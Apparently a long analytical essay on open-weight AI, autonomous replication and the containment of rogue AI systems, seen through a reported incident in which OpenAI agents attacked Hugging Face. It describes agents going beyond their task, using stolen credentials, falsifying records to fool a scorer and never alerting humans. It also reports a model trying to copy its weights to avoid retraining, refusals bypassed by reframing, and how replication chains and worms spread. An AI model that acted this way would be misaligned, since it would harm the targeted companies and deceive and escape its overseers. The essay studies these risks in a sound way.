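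Impossible tasks caused much of the trouble. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is somewhat reassuring about the motive, but it also means that agents seriously attacked a real company without any hostile aim, because they couldn't reach their goal honestly and would not give it up.

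### The few that refused

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined it. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that proposed it complied. OpenAI quotes other agents that "walked away" and says some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but it doesn't say how many.

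No agent tried to alert a human. The investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so would have been 0.99^1200, or about six in a million. So either the true chance was far below 1% or the agents' choices were closely linked. Probably both were true, since nearly all the agents were copies of one model in much the same situation.

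A group of agents from several developers might have done better. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, Claude models usually reported a teammate who confessed to cheating, while the other companies' models seldom did. A single agent inclined to report, if it had been on the message board with a working way to reach OpenAI's staff, could have ended the attack days earlier. This is a reason to have agents from different developers work together, though the benefit depends on which developers.

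### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, so everything known about the days after that comes from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, though the investigators say they disclosed any redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They couldn't run the research model themselves, and they did not study how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

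The records were also imperfect. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts had small gaps, and about 7% contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators caught were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer, not people, but the investigators can't rule out larger ones they missed.

The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that took some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators noticed no lies but write that they "cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied". The number of messages comes from the server's files and is probably accurate. The figures for motives and the finding that almost no agents thought of telling a human depend much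 more on the judgement of a model that had taken part.

### What the open model contributed

Advocates of wide access can fairly say that keeping a model secret did not make it safe. The attack came from a closed laboratory, mostly from a model outsiders had never seen. Hugging Face noticed the attack before the laboratory understood what its agents were doing. Delangue, whom OpenAI quotes in its first announcement, concludes that AI safety will not come from "any single company working in secret" and that every defender needs broad access to AI.

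GLM-5.2 was also useful even though it was very likely worse at hacking than the models it was analysing. Understanding a past attack is easier than devising one, so an open model some months behind the leading models may be good enough for this part of defence.

But the open model was used after the monitoring software had detected the intrusion, and it isn't clear how much of the attack the defence as a whole stopped. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running simultaneously. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but don't know why. The attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it lost time over that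 weekend. It might have fared much worse if the full group of agents had kept running for another week.

Developers can also equip defenders without publishing weights. After OpenAI learned what had happened, it brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which lets selected defenders use its models for security work. If Hugging Face had already been in such a programme, a hosted model might have processed the log. Open weights still have an advantage for small firms and hospitals, which are unlikely to be in a programme like this when an attack begins, provided they have the hardware and someone who can run the model.

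Using OpenAI's models would have had a drawback in this case, since one of them was among the attackers. Hugging Face would have had the same worry about its analyst that the METR and Redwood investigators had. GLM-5.2 avoided this problem because a different company had trained it, but a hosted model from Anthropic or Google would have avoided it too. The open weights mattered because nobody could refuse the request.

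### Many agents, two models

The strongest evidence for the opposite view is that having many agents gave little protection. The board had 1,200 agents, but nearly all of them ran on two models from one company. The agents met most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion, and communicating let them do things that Wijk and colleagues doubt any single agent of similar ability could have done. Some agents ruined their own attempts at the test to get information for the others, and the investigators saw little free-riding. The incentive problem that discourages companies from paying for each other's defence hardly affected the attackers.

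However, the copies did not all behave the same way. Most of the agents that refused or objected presumably ran on the same model as those that attacked, so an agent's behavior must have depended partly on what it had read and done so far. This is slight evidence against treating copies as a single system that always fails together. But the difference was too small to stop the attack, because the dissenters mostly left or argued over tactics.

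A second unreleased OpenAI model later misbehaved too. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, found material that the first group had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal server. The balance-of-power argument depends more on whether a model from another laboratory would have done the same. The incident doesn't show this, because GLM-5.2 did the job its operators gave it and never had the chance to join in. The breaches by Anthropic's and Meta's models that summer are a reason not to assume that it would have declined.

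How the agents were run also matters for open weights. In follow-up tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. It also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning, which did not cover the tests that led to the breach, would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand. These are the company's own results, obtained with hindsight. If they are roughly right, much of a hosted model's safety comes from the instructions, software and monitoring around it, and anyone who downloads a model decides whether to use any such safeguards. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

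Few owners would leave tens of thousands of agents running for days on hacking tasks, many of them impossible, so the same model might behave well for almost all of them. How reassuring that is depends on how many careless owners it takes to do serious harm, and on whether anybody can stop them. OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model and its derivatives by 25 July. A developer can do that only while it holds every copy.

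## Open weights and autonomous replication

When a developer does not hold every copy of a misaligned model, stopping the model depends partly on how well it can keep itself running elsewhere. *Autonomous replication* means that an AI system obtains computing power and runs working copies of itself without human help. The fifth premise of the balance-of-power argument is that defenders can stop a bad system before it spreads beyond their reach, which is much easier if AI systems can't replicate.

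### What a system needs to live outside human control

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) gave the original definition of *autonomous replication and adaptation*. A system is capable of it to the extent that it can make money (for example, through freelance work or cybercrime), turn money or other resources into computing power, install itself on new machines, and improve itself. Installing itself means copying both the weights and the *harness*, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of a task. *RepliBench*, a set of tests UK AISI released in 2025, adds persistence, which means keeping its machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

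| Need | If the developer keeps the weights | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The system must steal them | Anyone can download them |
| Computing power | It must rent or steal machines | The same |
| Money or stolen resources | It must earn, extort or steal | The same, with more competition for honest work |
| Persistence | It must avoid discovery and shutdown | The same, though a lost file is easy to replace |
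| Adaptation | It must cope with new machines and new defences | The same |

The 2023 definition does not require a system to steal its own weights. The researchers wanted a threshold that would still be useful if a model leaked, because the system might then already have access to its weights, and people could fine-tune it to bring out more of its abilities. The same is true of an open-weight model from the day of its release.

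Published weights might also help a closed model that can't get its own weights out, since it could install an open model somewhere else and give it instructions. The open model would probably be weaker, and its goal would come from those instructions rather than from the closed model's training. It would be less than a copy of the closed model, but might be enough for some purposes.

Money remains a constraint on autonomous replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of renting an A100, a data-centre chip that can run a mid-sized open model, at $1 to $2 an hour. That is roughly $730 to $1,460 a month. A copy must earn that much to keep running, and twice as much to pay for a second copy as well. The spread of AI makes this money harder to earn honestly, because anyone else can rent the same chip, run the same model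 and offer the same work without having to hide. Competition should therefore push income from such work down towards the cost of the chip, and a rogue system would probably have to rely on crime or stolen machines.

A self-replicating AI would also need somewhere to keep its money. Banks check their customers' identities, but *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes how an agent could use cryptocurrency to buy virtual machines and install copies of itself on them.

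### METR's threat model and the developers' frameworks

In November 2024 METR introduced *rogue replication* as a distinct threat, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. A year later, in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated rogue replication as one of two main precursors to an AI takeover, the other being AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. If AI systems can do neither, METR thinks the risk of a takeover is probably low.

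METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes. An aggressive extrapolation of the trend in task length gave about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, and METR considered even 20 hours too little for rogue replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the estimated threshold at tasks that take weeks. METR also thought that test scores exaggerated what agents could do in practice. It had seen agents solve hour-long coding problems but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, whereas a rogue system would have to outwit police and fraud investigators. METR concluded that agents developed over the next six months were very unlikely to manage rogue replication.

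That judgement assumed that OpenAI's progress stayed on trend, and the six months ended in about May 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July kept going for days, but they ran on OpenAI's own computers. They never had to acquire and defend the resources they needed to keep running, which METR had expected agents to fail to do.

Developers' safety frameworks list which abilities require stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's framework originally included autonomous replication among the abilities that triggered its third level of safeguards. The 2024 version made it a checkpoint that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for that level. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from its tracked abilities to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. Meanwhile, Air and colleagues report, AISI's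 measure of this ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

A hosted model that knows how to set up copies of itself still has to steal its own weights first, so a company that keeps its weights private can fairly argue that guarding them may matter more than testing for replication. A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on this argument, because the model no longer has to steal them. Under its December policy, DeepSeek at least assesses loss of control separately before publishing a model.

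### Copying onto a machine the researchers supply

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process but gave the systems access to the target machine. They built 32 AI systems, each on a different model. They mainly chose open models because a copy of an agent that depends on OpenAI's server stops when OpenAI switches that server off.

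Pan and colleagues told each system to replicate itself, gave it ten attempts, and provided credentials for a second virtual machine with a suitable chip. They did not explain how to do it, and they left some necessary software off the list of requirements so that the system would have to identify what was missing. An attempt succeeded if the model and its harness were both running on the second machine and responded to a greeting.

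Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The two best, including one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in seven attempts out of ten. Even a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, sometimes succeeded. Models with greater general ability succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.69. Installing a copy therefore seems to be a fairly ordinary software task that gets easier as models improve. The experiment does not show that any of the systems could have obtained a machine on its own.

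### RepliBench and the missing skills

AISI divided replication into its component skills and tested seven frontier models on 20 families of tasks. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families when given the hardest variants. Allowing ten attempts is lenient, because a model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would meet the standard. Outside a test, a failed first attempt might alert someone.

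The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a simulated identity check, which required a convincing fake photograph and identity document, though AISI expected this to get easier as image generators improved. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably, and to steal weights behind realistic defences. Publishing the weights removes the need to steal them, which was one of the three obstacles AISI found hardest for models.

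UK AISI designed RepliBench mainly to provide evidence that a model can't replicate on its own. A model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate autonomously, but a model that can do them all might still fail to combine them. Low scores don't always mean low ability, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not attempted, or refused tasks after identifying the environment as a simulation.

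### Hacking and copying in one run

Air and colleagues, at the safety group Palisade Research, combined hacking and replication in one test in May 2026. An agent had to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, copy a model and its harness there, and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered queries. The open models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they copied those of the open model Qwen3.5-122B.

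| Model | Runs | Refused | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 56% | 33% | 15% |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their success rates, which is reasonable for measuring ability. The rate over all runs, which is lower, better reflects what the models did when asked. But refusals offer little protection in open models, because people can fine-tune them away. Air and colleagues also found that the models refused inconsistently and that describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test could get around the refusals.

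Qwen3.6-27B did better than the larger Qwen3.5-122B, but the samples are small. It succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%. It also used a different harness. More importantly, it did this on a single A100, while Qwen3.5-122B needed two of the more powerful H100 chips.

Qwen3.6-27B also copied itself from one machine to the next. Given a single prompt on a server in Canada, it broke into machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, exploiting a different flaw each time. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and the three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would work. If each hop independently had a 33% chance of success, about 4% of chains would complete all three. In a separate experiment with Qwen3.5-122B, researchers restarted the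 agent at each stage, and the success rate fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

The targets were easy to attack: each had one simple planted flaw, no firewall or monitoring, and login details stored where real applications rarely keep them. The agents also knew which machine to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the agents to do worse in a company with even moderate monitoring. He thought the demonstration was probably a first, but noted that malware has copied itself between machines for decades. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also calls the threat less novel than it seems.

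### Being able to replicate and being inclined to

The systems in Pan's and Air's studies copied themselves because they were instructed to. There is less evidence about whether a model would do so without being told to.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. The researchers told agents to keep a service available while an automated process kept shutting down instances of it. The agents were the service, but nobody told them to replicate. Of 21 model variants, 18 launched extra copies in at least some runs. Only seven ever set up a separate copy out of the process's reach, the only solution that worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, in 70% of runs, while many others kept adding copies where the process was removing them.

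The results are weak evidence of a drive to survive, because a competent human administrator given those instructions would also have started a spare copy. But they show that a model can have a reason to replicate without valuing its own survival. An agent that needs more computing power to finish a task could also have such a reason.

Some models have tried to copy their own weights to avoid being changed. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus tried this in 35% to 80% of trials after being fine-tuned on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without the fine-tuning, the rate was 0.5%. The behaviour seems rare outside such contrived situations. When AISI published RepliBench, it suggested that the main barrier to models escaping might be a lack of ability rather than motivation. According to Air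 and colleagues, AISI later reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests, although models had become much more capable of it. This suggests that a lack of motivation was also holding models back, at least in the conditions AISI tested.

A model's lack of any inclination to replicate is less reassuring once its weights are public, because anyone running it can tell it to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a single person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards and telling it to survive and spread. Someone has already tried a crude version of this with ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm, but it achieved nothing. If a million people have a model and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing such an agent, the chance that at least one will is about 63%. For a widely downloaded model, it is therefore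 safer to assume that somebody will tell it to replicate, and to assess how far it would get.

### Small models and scarce chips

Sceptics can point out that a model small enough to run on millions of machines may be too weak to do great harm, while a stronger one needs hardware that few machines have. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 would need thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. Air and colleagues accept that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable chips. They think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding such servers that are both reachable and vulnerable.

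O'Reilly adds that an intruder would be very conspicuous if it sent 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every machine it hacked. Air and colleagues observe that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, and these places are also the most likely to have the chips. That helps a rogue system at an AI company or a research cluster but not in an ordinary office.

How fast AI agents could spread depends heavily on the supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a Palisade simulator that applies the measured speeds and success rates to an unlimited supply of targets. In this simulation, Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, so the number doubles about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls the figure an upper limit.

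Spread was far slower in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which tested a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The worm was built around an unmodified open-weight model that fits on one A100. In seven days it copied itself to about 20 machines on average, growing roughly linearly before slowing down. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and none had active defences, so a real network would probably have slowed the worm further. Guan and colleagues also wrote the tools that installed each copy, because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to do this itself.

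The worm got round part of the hardware problem by having copies on machines without a suitable chip send their queries to a machine that had one. This let it spread to devices that could not run the model. Only five of the 33 machines in the main experiment were meant to have a suitable chip, and the researchers simulated these chips with a shared pool. In a separate test with chips attached to the machines, the worm installed a working model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. People would have to release this malware, but a rogue AI could use the same arrangement.

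A rogue system might eventually not need data-centre chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested small models on cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the replication steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

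Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 at this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, with working replicators possible soon after. Their forecast extends a trend that may not hold, and they work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in such warnings. But other results also show models improving. In Air and colleagues' tests of open models, Qwen3.5-35B never completed a replication, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 13% of runs. Claude Opus's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Sceptics are therefore probably wrong to rely on small models staying as weak as they are now.

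Replication on cheap devices would be slow, since Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of copies would take days to double. At one doubling every two days, a single copy would take about four weeks to become 13,000. That leaves defenders more time than the Palisade simulation does, but the copies would be harder to remove. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says AI systems are relatively straightforward to shut down while confined to data centres, but much harder once they have spread widely to other machines, such as personal computers.

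The sceptical case is stronger as a claim about relative power. The advances that improve small models also improve the large ones that defenders can run in data centres. Guan and colleagues note that the classes of chip they used have shipped in the millions. If two million were in use, 13,000 copies with one chip each would occupy less than 1% of them. In the majority case, a population of that size would be far from outweighing everyone else. In the one-is-enough case, its share of the chips hardly matters, because the danger depends on whether a small model can do the particular harmful thing. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, so if Zhou and Freeman are right, small models trail it by only about six months in their ability to replicate. If models on cheap hardware gain other dangerous abilities as quickly, defenders will have little time between the first open model with such an ability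 and one that can run on a television box.

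## Stopping a model that is already loose

The fifth premise holds even if a rogue system can copy itself, as long as defenders can stop it in time. How hard that is depends on where the copies are and whether people or the system itself keep them running.

| Situation | What defenders can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights that only people run | Take down download pages, warn owners, offer a repaired version | Each owner decides whether to stop |
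| A rogue system on a few known machines | Disconnect the machines, cut their power, cancel stolen credentials | They may not know about every copy |
| A rogue population across many owners and countries | Make machines harder to rent, pay for and break into | Nobody has authority over all the machines |

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can't remotely delete or disable the copies of a model that people have downloaded. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a million people had downloaded a model and 99.9% of them deleted it, 1,000 copies would remain, and any of their owners could upload the model again. Withdrawing a faulty model would still help as long as only people were running it, because far fewer of them would be using it.

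In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) doubts that a developer could prove it had deleted a model, even one it never released. Training places many copies of the weights on different chips and saves many intermediate versions, and the developer could have secretly kept one. If a developer shares the weights with a small group, the authorities may be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but they would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy. They have much less chance of stopping the spread once thousands of strangers have the file.

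### How well safeguards survive modification

A developer can't repair copies it doesn't control, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights on release day. OpenAI tested how much protection would last in gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its abilities intact.

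OpenAI then trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal biology benchmarks and did worse on the other three. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either area. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

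OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss therefore rested on the model being too weak to be very dangerous without its safeguards, since those safeguards could be removed. That reasoning becomes less reassuring as open models improve. The estimate of the model's danger may also become too low, because people can apply better fine-tuning methods to the same weights years later. The study examined what a malicious person could make the model do, so it doesn't show what a misaligned model might do by itself.

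Dangerous knowledge is harder to restore when it was left out of a model's training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase, with no apparent loss of ability in other subjects. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

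Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, a tiny fraction of the budget that Wallace and colleagues gave their attacker. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a web search. Adding *circuit-breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, made this harder. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

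Filtering does not always work. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained without the halving. Casper and colleagues take the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* as a sign that the details of the filtering matter.

Filtering also deprives legitimate users of the knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project by AE Studio with Anthropic, describes a training method meant to avoid this. During training, text on a sensitive subject always updates a small separate module and only sometimes updates the rest of the model. The developer can later delete the module. For instance, it could publish a version without the virology module and keep the full version for vetted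 laboratories.

In a model with 800 million parameters and four such modules, deleting a module removed a subject about as well as filtering did. Deletion worked better than filtering when half the training text had no subject labels. In that case, the modular model performed only as well on removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model performed as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

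Anthropic's July statement on open weights calls this work promising, but Roland and colleagues describe it as preliminary and say Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, and their simulated attacker fine-tuned on about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. They don't know whether the separation survives later training to follow instructions. Larger models fell further behind unrestricted models of the same size on the removed subjects, but they were still better at those subjects than smaller models were.

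None of this does much to stop a model from going rogue. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to refuse harmful requests. A misaligned aim seems more like a tendency than a body of facts. The skills a system needs to copy itself are largely ordinary programming and system administration, which most customers want. Roland and colleagues accept that abilities which overlap this much may be impossible to separate. But removing knowledge could limit the damage. A rogue model that knew nothing about virology would be less likely to put the world in the one-is-enough case.

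### When defenders know where the copies are

A rogue system is easiest to stop when it runs on a few identified machines. Defenders can disconnect the machines or cut their power, though this also disrupts whatever else was running on them. They can remove copies at different times and still eliminate the system, as long as the average copy makes fewer than one new copy before someone removes it.

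If the number of copies would double in time T without interference, the population shrinks when copies last less than T/ln 2 on average, or about 1.44 × T. With a doubling time of two days, as might happen on cheap home devices, defenders have to remove copies within an average of 2.9 days. With the 53-minute doubling time in Palisade's simulation, they have about 76 minutes. A competent security team might meet the 2.9-day limit without much automation, but meeting the 76-minute limit would require automatic detection and removal.

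This calculation assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. If copies last an hour in well-run companies but a year in neglected networks, the neglected networks can keep the population going. If the model's weights have been published, anyone can also start a new outbreak after defenders have cleared the last one, so defenders would have to keep removing copies this quickly for as long as the model remained dangerous.

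### When the copies are spread across many owners

Once copies are running in many countries, no single organisation can switch them off, but several can make it harder for them to persist. Cloud providers can check who rents their chips. Barnett would make these checks more effective by restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing remotely. Most AI computing power is already in relatively few large data centres, so this would mainly preserve the present arrangement. He also suggests requiring new chips to report their location to work. But these measures would give a few cloud companies and governments more control over who can use AI, which many supporters of open weights want to avoid.

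Patching fixes the flaws a rogue system uses to break into machines. It also keeps out criminals, so it would be worth doing even if no rogue AI ever appeared. But a patch doesn't remove a copy that is already inside a machine or stop the system from renting machines legally.

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze accounts. A copy that rents its chips needs money every month, so a freeze could shut it down quickly, though a copy on a stolen machine would keep running. Freezing the wrong accounts would lock people out of their own money, and such mistakes seem likely to increase as people let legitimate AI agents make payments. Financial controls work best alongside patching, because a system that can't pay for computers has to steal them, and patching makes that harder.

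### The global options RAND examined

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if these measures failed. He assumes that a rogue AI is spreading worldwide and is likely to cause an imminent catastrophe. He looks only at technical options that might work globally and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice.

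One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and coverage of a tenth of the world's land about 150. The effect on computers is very uncertain, partly because buildings shield them. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse's field strength tenfold. The pulses could devastate power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Even without retaliation, the pulses would damage the computers and communications people needed to fight any surviving copies of the model.

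Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very harmful, since finance, public safety and industrial control systems depend on it. It would also be difficult, because the internet has no central switch. The United States might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because American organisations run most of its central servers. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and major groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. A shutdown would at best contain the rogue AI, and people would then have to organise to remove it without the internet.

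The third option is to use AI against AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power a rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete its copies. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative.

Hunter/killer AI applies the balance-of-power argument literally, by using one AI to defeat another. It would have to be good enough at hacking to enter the infected machines, strong enough to defeat the rogue AI, and obedient enough to stop afterwards. Vermeer suspects the last two requirements may conflict, because restrictions that keep it under control could also make it lose. One advantage is that it could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI "might need to scrounge for resources". It would presumably also enter computers whose owners had not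 agreed, some of them in hostile countries. If it were developed from the same line of models as the rogue AI, it might have the same fault. Vermeer imagines narrow tools with little independence, which reduces that danger, but a separately trained model would be a better choice.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore very important. The study shows that one country acting alone at the last minute would probably do badly. It doesn't show that defenders in general would fail, since it leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. Some planning has begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants acted as the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI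 agents.

### Whether a release can end governments' control

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that publishing a sufficiently dangerous model could end governments' ability to restrain AI. He has in mind an international agreement that limits how much computing power anyone may use for training. Governments could enforce this because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. Running the finished model takes only a few, so once a dangerous model was public, governments would have to monitor every small group of chips that could run it. Barnett thinks such a release would be almost impossible to reverse, whereas regaining track of AI chips that had spread too widely would only be difficult.

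He isn't claiming that this has already happened, since his proposed agreement would let people go on using existing models. But his category of "catastrophically dangerous" models is broad, and includes those that people could modify to cause catastrophic harm and those that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor. He admits that nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. A supporter of open weights could fairly answer that this reasoning would justify withholding almost any strong model.

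The main argument on the other side is that a rogue population would have to compete for computing power with lawful users who have far more money. A lawful business doesn't have to hide from the police or replace machines that defenders take back, so it can usually pay more for the same chip. As chips become more valuable, their owners also have more reason to notice when someone else is using them. Old servers and home devices, which nobody watches closely, might still be available, but they are the least powerful.

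This makes it even less likely that rogue copies would hold most of the world's AI resources. It is a weaker reply to Barnett, because governments still couldn't be sure that nobody was running the model he fears on a few unmonitored chips. Lawful users also limit the number of copies only by occupying chips, so they won't eliminate the remaining copies unless some of them look for rogue systems.

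### Selection among the copies

Removing copies also changes the mix of those that remain. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in 2023 that natural selection would act on AI systems as it does on living things. If copies differ in ways that affect how long they last, and pass those differences on, the longer-lasting versions become more common, whatever the original model's aims were.

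Suppose a rogue population has 1,000 copies, ten of which happen to be good at hiding. Each week defenders remove half of the ordinary copies and a tenth of the hidden ones. After ten weeks, about one ordinary copy and three or four hidden ones are left, so the hidden share has risen from 1% to nearly 80%. The removals alone cause this shift, even if no copy has the goal of surviving. If the hidden copies then increase by more than about 11% a week before removals, their number grows despite the removals.

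Selection needs variation, and exact copying produces none. Copies of a model can still differ if their owners fine-tune them, if they have different instructions or saved notes, or if they modify themselves. Open-weight models already vary a lot because people have made so many versions of them. Copies of a stolen closed model would be more alike at first, and a capable system might keep them that way so that their aims didn't drift from its own.

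The versions that persist need not be the most harmful. A copy that attacks hospitals gets noticed, while one that uses little computing power may escape detection for years. Selection might therefore make a rogue population quieter for a time, as well as harder to remove. It could also mislead defenders, because the copies they catch and study would tend to be the worst at hiding.

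## Whether a balance among AI systems keeps people in control

People may not be among the powers that balance each other, even if no AI system dominates and defenders remove every rogue one. The researcher Carl Shulman gave an example in a comment on Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). AI systems take over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI systems and army still obey people, and all three states coexist. Of the three populations, only the Japanese still have a say in that world. Shulman thought it more likely that people would keep control everywhere or lose it everywhere. But his example shows why the sixth premise, that a balance among AI systems leaves people in control, needs a separate argument.

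### A shock that sets off many failures

Christiano's essay describes how people could lose control of many separate AI systems at about the same time. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure. A police force that uses it to reduce reported crime may prevent crimes or just suppress complaints. As people delegate more decisions, the gap between what is measured and what people want grows, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone badly wrong.

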